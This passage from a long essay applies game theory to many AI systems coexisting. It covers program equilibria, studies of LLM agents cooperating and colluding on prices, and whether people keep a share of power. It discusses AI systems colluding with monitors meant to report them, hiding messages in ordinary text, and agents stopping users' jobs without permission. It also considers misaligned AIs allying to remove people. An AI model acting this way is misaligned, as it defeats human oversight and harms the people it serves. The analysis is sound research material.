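| 100 | 0.33 | 63% | 0.90 |
| 300 | 0.33 | 95% | None is high enough |

Without errors, the size of the group makes little difference. With three hundred systems and a 1% error rate, cooperation would almost certainly collapse after the first round anyway, so a system has little to lose by cheating. Thirty systems with the same error rate still have a reason to contribute if *δ* is at least 0.42, but they lose most of the benefit of cooperating. If *δ* is 0.95, each gets the equivalent of about 1.3 units per round instead of 3.

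A more tolerant rule would end cooperation only if at least three systems appeared to keep their units in the same round. The chance of a false alarm then falls to 0.3% per round, and with a *δ* of 0.95 each system gets the equivalent of about 2.9 units. But a single cheat ends cooperation only 3.4% of the time, so *δ* has to be at least 0.94 to deter it.

*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) proves that this problem is general. If each player's actions are subject to independent errors, punishing the whole group can sustain cooperation only if the players' patience grows exponentially with the size of the group. Suppose all the players stop cooperating for a while whenever too few of them appear to have contributed. In a large group, the chance that one player's choice triggers the punishment is tiny compared with the chance that the punishment happens at all. The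 group can avoid this only by setting the threshold so low that punishment almost never happens. But then one player's choice almost never triggers it either, so the punishment has to be enormous to deter anyone.

Punishing only the system that appears to have cheated works much better. In the pool game, a system that appears to have kept its unit could be fined. With 1% errors, cheating raises its chance of being fined from 1% to 99%, so a fine of about 0.92 units cancels the 0.9 units it gains by cheating. An honest system loses less than 0.01 units per round on average to mistaken fines, whether the group has thirty members or three hundred. The other systems could refuse to deal with any system that didn't pay, but this would be a weak threat against one that didn't need them.

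Targeted punishment requires information about each member. Sugaya and Wolitzky showed that cooperation is impossible under any rule if the information per player is small compared with how heavily players discount the future. A single measure of total output is therefore not enough for a large group. Random audits work nearly as well as any other method. If inspectors checked a tenth of the systems each round, the fine in the example would have to be about 9.2 units.

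Some large human groups cooperate in this way. Sugaya and Wolitzky mention a federation of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers in Quebec, which controls over 90% of Canadian production. It monitors each member's sales and can fine those who break the rules, seize their syrup and eventually take their farms. Cooperation doesn't depend on members fearing that one cheat will make the whole arrangement collapse.

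AI systems might monitor one another more accurately than people do, which would help them keep agreements about electricity or computing power. Repeated dealings would still offer little protection against an attack that permanently disabled its victims, because the victims could not retaliate.

### Programs that read one another's code

AI systems might be able to cooperate even if they meet only once, provided they could read one another's code. Suppose each player submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the others before it chooses. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could gain by changing only its own program.

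In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, both players could submit a program that cooperates only if the other program is identical to itself. The two programs match, so both players get 2. A player that submits anything else makes the other program defect and gets at most 1. The same idea works in the pool game. If each of thirty programs contributes only when all the others are identical to it, a player that submits a different program gets 1 instead of 3.

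In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could get by choosing their strategies independently, provided each player gets at least as much as the others could hold it to if they all tried to punish it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that his proof relies on programs that compare code, and that these are very fragile. If two developers write slightly different versions of the same program, the two versions defect against each other.

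One more robust program is DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which searches all proofs up to a certain length and cooperates only if one shows that its opponent will cooperate with it. It can't be exploited, because a sound proof can't show that a defector cooperates.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they can search long enough for a proof, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. If a short proof that both cooperate existed, each copy would find it and cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A proof that both cooperate therefore exists, and both copies find it.

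*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof checker Lean to verify results of this kind for two players. It also studies programs that have only partial information about each other. In its experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, giving programs more information increased the cooperation they could sustain in equilibrium, and also increased cooperation in populations where the more successful programs spread.

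Cooperation between AI systems is not always good for people. Duclaux and colleagues worry about collusion, for example between an AI and another AI meant to report its misbehaviour. Developers might prevent this by limiting what the two can learn about each other, but the same limits could make it harder for AI systems to keep agreements that benefit everyone.

### Simulating twenty-nine other programs

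Large neural networks are so complicated that it may be impossible to prove what they will do. It may be easier to run a copy and see what it does. But if two programs each simulate the other before deciding, the simulated copies start simulations of their own and the process never ends.

Caspar Oesterheld, one of the three researchers, had proposed a solution for two players in 2019. With a small probability *ε*, a program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does in the simulation. If *ε* is 0.1, a chain of simulations between two such programs ends after nine steps on average, and both cooperate. Against such a program, a player that always defects meets cooperation only 10% of the time, so it gets 1.2 on average instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating.

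With thirty players, each program would have to simulate 29 others, and each of those would simulate 29 more. Cooper and colleagues showed that the process may never end if each program starts more than one simulation on average. A program that cooperates without simulating anyone with probability *ε* starts 29(1 − *ε*) simulations on average, so *ε* must be at least 28/29, or about 97%.

That would ruin the incentive to cooperate, because a system that always kept its unit would get 3.8 units instead of 3, with about 28 of the other 29 still contributing on average. A smaller *ε* would make the punishment more reliable, but the programs might never reach a decision. Even with three players, if *ε* were 0.1, a program would have only about an 11% chance of finishing.

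Simulating just one other program, chosen at random, avoids this explosion. In the pool game, thirty programs that copy the action in that one simulation can sustain full contribution if *ε* is no more than about 0.07. When one system keeps its unit, the others gradually copy it and everyone loses.

This method fails if the group needs to punish a particular system. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2 and sees it defect. Player 2 may have cheated, or it may be punishing player 3 for cheating, so player 1 can't tell which of them to punish.

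Cooper and colleagues found a better solution that requires all the programs to read the same list of random numbers:

1. Each program finds the first number on the list that is below *ε*, and counts how many numbers come before it. Because they share the list, they all get the same count.
2. If the count is zero, the program acts without simulating anyone.
3. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs with numbers removed from the start of the list, so that their counts are lower than its own.
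4. It looks at what each program did in these simulations, as if they were earlier rounds of a repeated game, and decides whether to cooperate or punish.

Every simulation has a lower count than the one that started it, so the process ends. A simulated program can't detect that it is in a simulation, so it can't behave well there and then cheat in the real game. The programs can also identify which of them cheated first.

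A direct implementation would still be very slow. With thirty programs and a count of nine, it would run at least 30⁹ simulations, or about 20 trillion. Most of these are duplicates, so if the programs store and reuse their results, they need only 30 simulations for each step, or 270 in total.

With this method, the programs can achieve any result the players could reach together, provided every player does better than the others could force it to accept. Apart from borderline cases, this gives the same result as Tennenholtz's theorem for any number of players, without requiring identical code.

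### What is impossible without shared random numbers

If each program has its own random numbers, some agreements become impossible. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If only one tries to run off with more, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing. Two pirates can prevent this if they each hire a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9, but one lawyer isn't enough to stop a thief.

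Suppose the first pirate's program cheats only when its random numbers take certain values, which happens 75% of the time. The other two programs can each detect this at most 75% of the time, independently of each other, so often only one of them hires a lawyer, which achieves nothing. The first pirate gets 10.75 pieces on average, more than the 10 he would get by cooperating. If the others respond to cheating by trying to steal the gold themselves, he still gets about 10.66.

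More elaborate simulations don't solve the problem. A program can cheat only when its own chain of simulations is unusually deep, and another program can detect this only when its chain is deeper still. Each pirate would therefore need a deeper chain than the others often enough to catch them cheating, but they can't all have the deeper chain that often. Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared random numbers, no method based purely on simulation can guarantee full cooperation among the pirates.

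Independent random numbers are enough for other agreements, such as those where each player's action adds or subtracts a fixed amount from everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. The pool game has this property, since each contribution always gives every system 0.1 units. Resistance to an aggressor doesn't, because it takes sixteen participants to succeed. Systems that had to act together against an aggressor might therefore need a source of random numbers that they all trusted.

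A program equilibrium also protects only against a system that changes its program alone. If any sixteen of thirty systems can take everything, sixteen of them can agree to submit new programs and take all 30 units. Reading one another's code would make their coalition more reliable, but it would not make any division of the units stable.

### Checking real AI systems

Real AI systems may find it hard to understand one another's inner workings. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä argues that systems built with current methods may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. Scientists still don't fully understand how a worm with 302 neurons works, despite having a complete map of the connections between them. People also have a shared evolutionary history that helps them judge one another's honesty, and AI systems from different developers might lack anything similar.

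More advanced systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read so that they could make more deals. Even then, before letting anyone inspect it, a system could secretly arrange something outside its own code, such as an attack by other machines.

An approximate reading of another system's code may be good enough for some agreements. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to interpret what an opponent's code is likely to do, without a formal proof. The models would recognise two differently written programs as equivalent, but they might misinterpret a misleading program.

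Leskelä also considers an arbitrator, a far more powerful system that the others build together to judge whether each one intends to keep its promises. It would not need the power to punish anyone. If all the systems watched its construction, none could easily bias it. The arbitrator would take a lot of resources, because it would have to stay far more powerful than the systems it judged, so it would be worth building only if the deals it made possible were worth more than those resources. In the pool game, full contribution adds 60 units per round, so the thirty systems could together spend up to 60 units per round on the arbitrator without ending up worse off.

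AI systems could use fewer resources by relying on trust that already exists. Suppose systems A and B were built in similar ways and can understand each other, while B and C have worked together for years. A and C can then make an agreement through B. Game theorists have ways to calculate what B should get for connecting them. Under one of these, the Myerson value, if A and C can gain 12 units only through B, each of the three gets 4. If A and C could trust each other directly, they would get 6 each and B would get nothing. B may therefore have a reason to keep them from trusting each other.

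Developers could also use cryptography to make some promises binding. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* points to systems that already coordinate trading algorithms with large sums at stake. Such a system can hold a deposit and release it when certain conditions are met, but it can't verify what an AI does on machines the system can't access.

Leskelä notes that the ability to make believable promises would also make threats more effective. A system that could prove it would attack anyone who refused to pay might collect payments without ever attacking. Its victims could protect themselves by proving that they would never pay, as long as they did so before the threat arrived.

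## How today's AI agents behave when they meet one another

Game theory can show which agreements AI systems could keep, but not whether they would reach them. Researchers have begun to test this by putting agents built on language models into simple games, simulated markets and shared workplaces.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues had six language models play four social dilemmas against one another, and told every agent to maximise its own points. Two were the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the third, the trust game, an investor decides whether to rely on a partner who can share the returns or keep them. In the fourth, the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price, and whoever names the lower one takes a bonus from the other.

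When the agents played a game only once, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned before answering. The exception was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which cooperated about half the time in three of the games and lost points to the other models.

The researchers then added rules that can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows how these rules work. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

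With repetition, the same players meet again and can punish defection, as in the repeated pool game. In CoopEval, the threat of permanent defection makes cooperating worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 50%, and the actual chance was 80%. Reputation relies on a similar threat, but agents get new partners every round and see a record of each partner's past actions.

Mediation lets players hand their decision to a third party whose plan everyone can read. Under one good plan, the third party cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never earns less than defecting. It earns 2 points instead of 1 if the other player also delegates, and the same amount if the other player doesn't.

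Contracts change the payoffs. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 1.5 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1.5 points, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector also earns 1.5, more than the 1 from defecting. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does.

The table gives average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that 0 is what players get if they all defect and 1 is what they get if they all cooperate. The last column comes from a simulated competition in which models that earned more made up a growing share of the population.

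| Rules | Average payoff | Average payoff after competition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the partner's record | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation, but universal defection is also an equilibrium under each of them. The large differences in the table therefore come from how the models used the mechanisms. The agents had to write and vote on their own contracts, and most did this well. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other agents did. GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator the group had chosen, which helps explain why mediation came second.

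Cooperation was much weaker when partners changed. Agents were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record, and they nearly always defected against a partner that had just defected. Early defections can spread this way, because an agent that punishes a defector looks like a defector to its next partner. Cooperation became rarer when agents could also see the earlier partners' records, which should have helped them distinguish punishment from unprovoked defection. This is a poor sign for a world of many AI systems that often deal with strangers, unless they can use contracts.

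CoopEval's results on competition are relevant to the dispute over whether selection eliminates cooperation. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, the more cooperative models disappeared and everyone's payoff fell. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that cooperated less reliably became less common, and payoffs rose almost to the maximum. But CoopEval built enforcement into its games, so no agent could refuse to make a payment it had agreed to or bribe the mediator. The games also had at most three players.

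### Differences between developers and versions

The newer models behaved similarly in CoopEval's one-shot games, but models from different developers behave differently when the same players meet repeatedly. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds. The models were about equally good at coordinating, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

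Some of this gap may come from differences in how the models were tested. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of nine frontier models that played only against fixed strategies, such as always defecting, and played each combination once. GPT-5 Nano was one of sixteen models that also played against one another. Rates within that group still ranged from 1.5% to at least 56.8%.

A new version may also behave very differently from the one it replaces. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. An AI system that had learned to trust a company's agent might therefore have to learn again, after an upgrade, whether to trust it.

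The last round shows how the agents behaved when they knew that nobody could punish them afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds, compared with 10–20% for people in similar experiments. A long record of cooperation is therefore weak evidence of what a system would do once it could permanently disable its rivals.

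Models also differ when they write complete strategies instead of choosing individual moves. In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had models from four Chinese developers each write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One OpenAI model turned all the strategies into programs, so that differences in coding skill would not distort the comparison. Each simulated population then started with four agents of each type, and the more successful types replaced the others until one remained.

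The aggressive type took over in only 1% of runs with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 9% with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with the third expected if every type had been equally successful. Qwen's aggressive strategies, the harshest of all, never cooperated. Other strategies retaliated against them, and they earned 43% as much as Qwen's cooperative strategies. The aggressive type took over in an average of 5% of runs with the Chinese models, the same as with Western models in earlier work, so a model's developer mattered more than its country.

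### Strategies that others can read

AI systems that can read one another's programs could in theory cooperate even if they meet only once, but only if they understand what they read. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this understanding by giving language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asking them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

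The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names. It was still right 84% of the time after they replaced every name in the code with meaningless text, so it was mostly following the programs' logic. That accuracy is useful with one opponent but much less so with many. If its errors were independent, a system that read 29 rivals' programs with 88% accuracy would get them all right only about 2.5% of the time. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but their rivals may write more confusing programs.

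The researchers also had pairs of agents write programs that played against each other. All the agents used the open model Kimi K2 but had different instructions. Some had to earn as much as they could without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some could deceive their opponent where it helped, and the rest simply had to maximise their score. Each agent rewrote its program nine times, each time after seeing its opponent's previous version. The deceptive agents put misleading features into their code, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents.

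The type of agent that won in the long run depended on the game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over a population, depending on the starting mix. In the coin game, two players, each with its own colour, move around a grid collecting coins. A player earns one point for any coin it takes and loses two when the other player takes a coin of the first player's colour. In this game, the agents that only maximised their score always displaced both other types, so being able to read an opponent's program was not enough to protect cooperation.

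The agents also relied less on reading code as they gained experience, with their programs inspecting the opponent's code most in the first version and much less in later ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple rules that repeated the opponent's last move. Systems that expect to meet many times may therefore have little need to inspect each other's code, but systems that meet only once can't rely on experience.

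Players can write their strategies in plain language instead of code. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), one player holds 60 units and either splits them equally with another player or keeps them all. Each player's strategy is a short text that everyone can read, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each text implied splitting with each partner. Extra units are worth less to a player that already has many, so a player gains about five times as much from receiving half as it loses by giving half away.

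The main tournament had nine strategies. The winner shared only with partners that would share with it, and it received a share from eight of the nine strategies, counting its own copy. The strategy that always shared came eighth. The one that always took everything came last, because only the strategy that always shared gave it anything. The result depends on which strategies take part, since the one that always took everything would do well among many that always shared. It also depends on players following the strategies they publish, and real AI systems would have to prove that they do.

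### Sellers that keep prices high

Agents that learn to cooperate may do so at other people's expense. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents sell the same product in a simulated market for up to 1,000 rounds. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. They saw their own sales and profits and usually their rivals' past prices, but couldn't send messages. The researchers told them to value profit in the next round at 95% of profit in the current one, but didn't tell them to collude.

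Two such agents settled on an average price of $1.80 in all ten runs, 22% above the competitive price of $1.47. The competitive price is the one at which neither seller could gain in a single round by changing its own price. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three agents, 11% above it with four and 3% above it with five.

These percentages are all measured against the competitive price for two sellers, but that price falls as more sellers enter. The table instead gives the competitive price for each group's number of sellers, calculated from the market's demand formula. It also shows how far prices rose towards the monopoly price, which would maximise the sellers' combined profit.

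| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Rise above competitive price | Distance covered towards monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% | 26% |

Three agents therefore charged about what a monopolist would, and even five kept prices well above the competitive level. The groups of five never settled on a common price, and their figure is the lowest price any seller charged in the final round, so their average price was higher. Larger groups found it harder to collude. Two agents took about 195 rounds to settle on a price, and four took 542.

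One reason to expect this is that a seller in a larger group has more to gain by undercutting the rest, because it takes customers from more rivals and gives up a smaller share of the joint profit. In this market, two sellers can sustain the monopoly price by threatening a permanent return to competitive prices if they value the next round at 39% or more of the current one. Five sellers must value it at 62% or more. The agents' figure was 95%, so the groups of five had enough reason to collude but failed to agree on a price. Agents that were better at coordinating might have succeeded.

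Differences between the sellers also made collusion harder. When one agent optimized only for the current round, prices were 10% above the competitive level instead of 22%, because the prospect of retaliation didn't affect its choices. When one agent couldn't see its rival's past prices, prices were only 7% above the competitive level.

A simple example shows why it matters whether sellers can see each other's prices. Suppose a seller that undercuts its rival gains 1 unit now but loses 1 unit in every later round if the rival notices. If the rival always notices, a seller that values the next round at 50% or more of the current one has no reason to undercut. That threshold rises to 67% if the rival notices half the time, and to 91% if it notices one time in ten.

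When a language model was paired with an older kind of pricing program that learned by trial and error, prices stayed within 2–8% of the competitive level. The language model tried to hold its price steady, but the other program didn't respond to this signal. A difference in size between language models had almost no effect. When a model with 14 billion parameters faced the one with 32 billion, the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's lead, and prices rose 21%. A mixture of strong and weak AI systems would therefore not necessarily protect customers.

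Two agents running on a more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, raised prices by 57%, beyond even the monopoly price. Unequal patience and unequal information still weakened collusion, reducing the rise to 36% and 42% respectively, but prices remained higher than in any of the DeepSeek pairs. The researchers ran each of these tests only five times.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fish and colleagues reset finished simulations to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with ones that expressed worry about price wars, and reran the simulations from there. The agent then charged more, which is evidence that fear of retaliation helps keep prices high, as it does in human cartels.

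### Remedies for collusion

Garra tested three remedies on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents that were told not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the table, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Average price | Position between competitive and monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 0.57 |
| A warning that a regulator is watching | $1.58 | 0.24 |
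| A deduction from profits for overcharging | $1.51 | 0.08 |
| A third seller with random prices | $1.33 | −0.37 |

The deduction grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. Garra never told the agents about it, so they could only notice that high prices had become less profitable. The deduction worked nearly as well as a regulator could hope, but the simulated regulator knew the competitive price exactly, which real regulators don't.

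The third seller set prices close to $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Its presence lowered the competitive price for the other two to $1.39, and they charged even less. In this case, adding a competitor that ignored the others' signals lowered prices more than threatening the existing sellers did.

The wording of the instructions mattered about as much as the remedies. When Garra reminded agents that lower prices bring extra sales, they charged $1.40 on average without any regulation. These results come from one model, with seven runs per condition. The remedies also assume that regulators can change what agents see or earn, which would be much harder if the agents controlled the market.

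### One agent for everyone, or one for each person

Agents can fail to cooperate even when none is trying to exploit the others. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each serving one user, with a single coordinator serving all the users. In one environment, four to sixteen researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI models. In one case, their jobs needed 288 million tokens (the units of text that models process), but the budget was 100 million. The agents had to work out from their users' messages which jobs mattered most.

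| Model | Coordinator | Team that could exchange messages | Team without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

The figures are the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible result. Messages helped a great deal, but the teams still achieved less than half as much as the coordinator.

Many agents did nothing, especially in larger teams. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, or from about 2.6 active agents per team to 1.6. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The researchers used different scenarios for different team sizes, so size may not explain the whole decline.

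Agents running on OpenAI and Alibaba models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 agents and never for Opus 5 agents. Members of the group had good reason to resent this interference, but runs with it usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, probably because an agent was at least setting priorities.

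A team leader worked better. Paliskara and colleagues added an agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the rest, and every version improved the Claude teams' results at every team size. When the leader was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, though teams of sixteen did not. Teams can also do well without a leader if they know the priorities. In a related test, four agents had to get software changes approved before a deadline. Opus 5 teams without a leader achieved 81% of the possible value, compared with 97% for teams with one, but they did about as well once every agent knew the order of importance.

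The largest groups were in a simulated clinic, where between 17 and 52 agents each represented one patient. An urgent patient could get an appointment only if someone moved a routine appointment. Opus 5 teams handled 70.5% of urgent cases properly, compared with 84.3% for a coordinator. Opus 5 agents did worse here when they could message one another. In the same scenarios, they succeeded 81% of the time with only the shared calendar and patient notes, and 69.5% of the time when they could also send messages.

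Teams of Opus 5 agents failed to book some urgent patients in time when the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In 80% of these failures, at least one agent had all the facts, so lack of information was not the main problem. The agents often booked a later day instead of moving someone else's appointment. Instructions to give urgent patients a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call raised the success rate to 95.3%.

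Poor timing caused trouble when agents arranged group meals and trips. One user in each group made a particular request, such as eating early because of medication, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in about a third to a half of cases that agent acted before the message reached it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts by Opus 5 teams with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73% of these attempts succeeded, compared with 45% when they were rerun without it.

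In these comparisons, the coordinator had the advantage of serving every user by design, so nobody had to bargain over whose goals it would pursue or worry that it might betray them. Thirty rival AI systems would have to solve those problems before they could appoint a coordinator. Agents that work well together may still behave badly. Paliskara and colleagues cite work by Shen and colleagues on simulated consulting and software firms, in which teams of agents achieved more than individual agents but were less aligned.

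### From assigned goals to a system's own goals

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the agents their goals in a prompt, and adding one sentence to it could completely change the result. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5 mini agents to avoid collusion, prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. A system that had acquired its goals in training might not respond to such an instruction. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how well agents pursue a goal than about which goals future systems will have.

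If AI systems become better at pursuing their goals, game theory should predict their behaviour more accurately. CoopEval gives some support for this, since the newer models defected when that benefited them and mostly cooperated when the rules made cooperation the better choice. But game theory often allows several outcomes, and the differences between developers' models suggest that a system's training will influence which one occurs. Those differences may change with every new version.

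Coordination failures are probably the least likely to last. Agents that ignored their messages or left all the work to others improved once someone gave them a clear rule, and more capable agents might find such rules themselves. Greater ability would not remove conflicts of interest, and it could make collusion against outsiders easier. GPT-5 mini's higher prices are an early sign of this, though one comparison between two models can't establish a trend.

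The small games in these tests also leave out the actions that would matter most among powerful systems, such as destroying a rival, copying themselves or overpowering whoever enforces the contracts. An agent that cooperates to earn a few points may act differently when it could gain control of the world. The models may also have learned the familiar games from their training data. In CoopEval, they did best on the prisoner's dilemma, the most famous of the four games, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner warn that published writing about strategy may have influenced their agents' programs.

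Another gap is that most of the games and markets had only two to five players. The clinic had up to 52 agents, but they competed for appointments, not power. A more informative experiment would put thirty or more systems from different developers in one environment, give them their goals through training instead of a prompt, and let them break contracts or attack the enforcer. Researchers could add these conditions to CoopEval one at a time to see which makes cooperation collapse.

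## Would people keep a share of what is divided?

AI systems could keep every agreement they made with one another and still leave people with nothing, as the three organisations that divide up the planet do in one version of the Production Web. People would keep a share only if some of the systems cared about them, or if the systems gained more by leaving people a share than by taking it.

### One gamble or thirty

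Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people would be safer with many AI systems than with one. They suppose that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned with people. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 90% chance that it won't be aligned, but if a large number of systems coexist, about a tenth of them will be.

How much this helps depends on how many advocates people need. If the chances are independent, thirty systems include three advocates on average.

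| Advocates needed | Chance of at least that many among thirty systems |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 6 | 7% |
| 10 | 0.05% |
| 16 | Less than 0.000001% |

People therefore have better odds with thirty systems than with one if five advocates are enough, and worse odds if they need six or more. A single advocate might be enough if property is secure. Suppose the thirty systems own equal parts of an economy 3,000 times as large as today's. One advocate would then have 100 times today's output to spend on people. But if any sixteen systems could take everything from the rest, people would need a majority on their side. A few advocates could still help if both sides in a dispute needed their support. As Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out, small states often gain influence by joining coalitions.

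Having more systems does not by itself increase the share that people can expect. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, all systems get equal parts, and the aligned ones spend all of theirs on people. People then get 10% on average whether there is one system or thirty, but with one they get everything or nothing, while with thirty they usually get a small part. Anyone who cares mainly about human survival should prefer the small but more reliable share.

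This advantage disappears if shared training makes all thirty systems alike, because the chance of having at least one advocate is then 10%, the same as with a single system. If the systems are equally likely to be all alike or independent, the chance is 53%.

### Would hostile AI systems side with people?

People might not need advocates if they could play hostile systems off against one another. Systems with different goals have no loyalty to each other, so people could reward each one for reporting the others' plots. Ruthenis argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that this would fail because powerful rivals often cooperate against someone weaker. For example, oligarchs who fear and hate one another can still exploit the same population.

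The argument depends mainly on who can negotiate faster. Ruthenis imagines a member of a pre-industrial tribe who offers to help one colonial power trap another in return for protection. The offer is sensible, and the power considers it, but the two powers meet many times before their next meeting with the tribe. Each discovers the scheme and uses it in bargaining, and the rival eventually offers more than the tribe could. The powers then make a deal that leaves the tribe worse off, although they still hate each other. AI systems might similarly exchange thousands of proposals while a human committee considered one.

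AI systems might also be better at verifying one another's promises. They could agree to remove people and then merge into one successor, as Dai described. People couldn't safely join such an agreement if they had no way to check the successor's goals. A system that could check would have little reason to help them, because including people would leave less for the other parties.

Ruthenis thinks very capable systems might even conspire without communicating, because they would all reason in similar ways. Two criminals who know each other well might invent the same alibi when the police question them separately, while a third whom they barely know would tell a different story. If the systems can communicate, they could hide messages in ordinary text or code. People could use another AI to look for these messages, but the first one it found might be an attempt to recruit it.

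A reader replied that the systems probably wouldn't all be completely misaligned. Those that cared somewhat about people could form a coalition around that concern, since it would be the obvious thing to agree on. The fully misaligned systems might then form their own coalition, but only out of necessity, like the Axis powers in the Second World War. The reader also disputed the colonial history, arguing that colonial powers mostly competed with one another and that different tribes took different sides. The tribes' choices seem to have mattered, in the reader's view, since the Cherokee, for example, fared much better than the Pequot.

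Ruthenis accepted that this argument was stronger than the one the essay set out to refute. But Ruthenis asked how often colonised peoples had ended up better off, although the reader had not claimed that they generally did.

If the reply is right, systems that care about people only a little also count as advocates. Suppose three of thirty systems are fully aligned and another fifteen care about people a little, so that together they form a majority. The fifteen would protect people only while they had to give up little to do so, and the other twelve could try to bargain for their support. Such a coalition might save people's lives without giving them much influence.

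Another reader thought people could prevent conspiracies through the way they use AI. A system that handles each request separately, remembers nothing afterwards and can't tell who sent the request has little opportunity to plot. This precaution is useful for tasks like checking a medical treatment plan, but it is harder to apply to an agent that runs a company, which has to remember what it is doing and negotiate with others.

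### What people could claim in a bargain

People could also get a share by contributing something that the AI systems want. Suppose everyone together produces 100 units a year, and the AI systems could produce 99 without people. In any division in the core, the AI systems get at least 99, because they could produce that much on their own, so people get at most 1. If people could produce 0.4 units by themselves, they would reject anything less, so any share between 0.4 and 1 would be stable.

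In general, the most that people can claim is the total minus what the AI systems could secure without them. Growth in the total doesn't by itself raise this limit. If total output rose to 10,000 units and the AI systems could produce 9,999 alone, people could still claim at most 1.

The amount the AI systems could secure without people includes anything they could take by force. The table gives some possibilities, each with a total of 100 units.

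| Situation | AI systems could secure without people | Most that people could claim |
|---|---|---|
| People contribute only a little labour | 99 | 1 |
| People own vital power stations, which the AI systems can't seize | 60 | 40 |
| The AI systems can seize the power stations but would damage some of them | 95 | 5 |
| People could destroy valuable equipment before they lost | 80 | 20 |
| The AI systems need human courts because they don't trust one another | 70 | 30 |

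The last situation is the most hopeful for people in a world of many AI systems, because the systems' distrust of one another makes human institutions valuable. But the systems would save up to 30 units a year by learning to trust one another directly. If Ruthenis is right that they could verify one another better than people can, this income might not last.

These limits apply only to what people can demand. An aligned system might give them far more than 1 unit, just as parents support children who contribute nothing to the household's income.

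### War between people and AI systems

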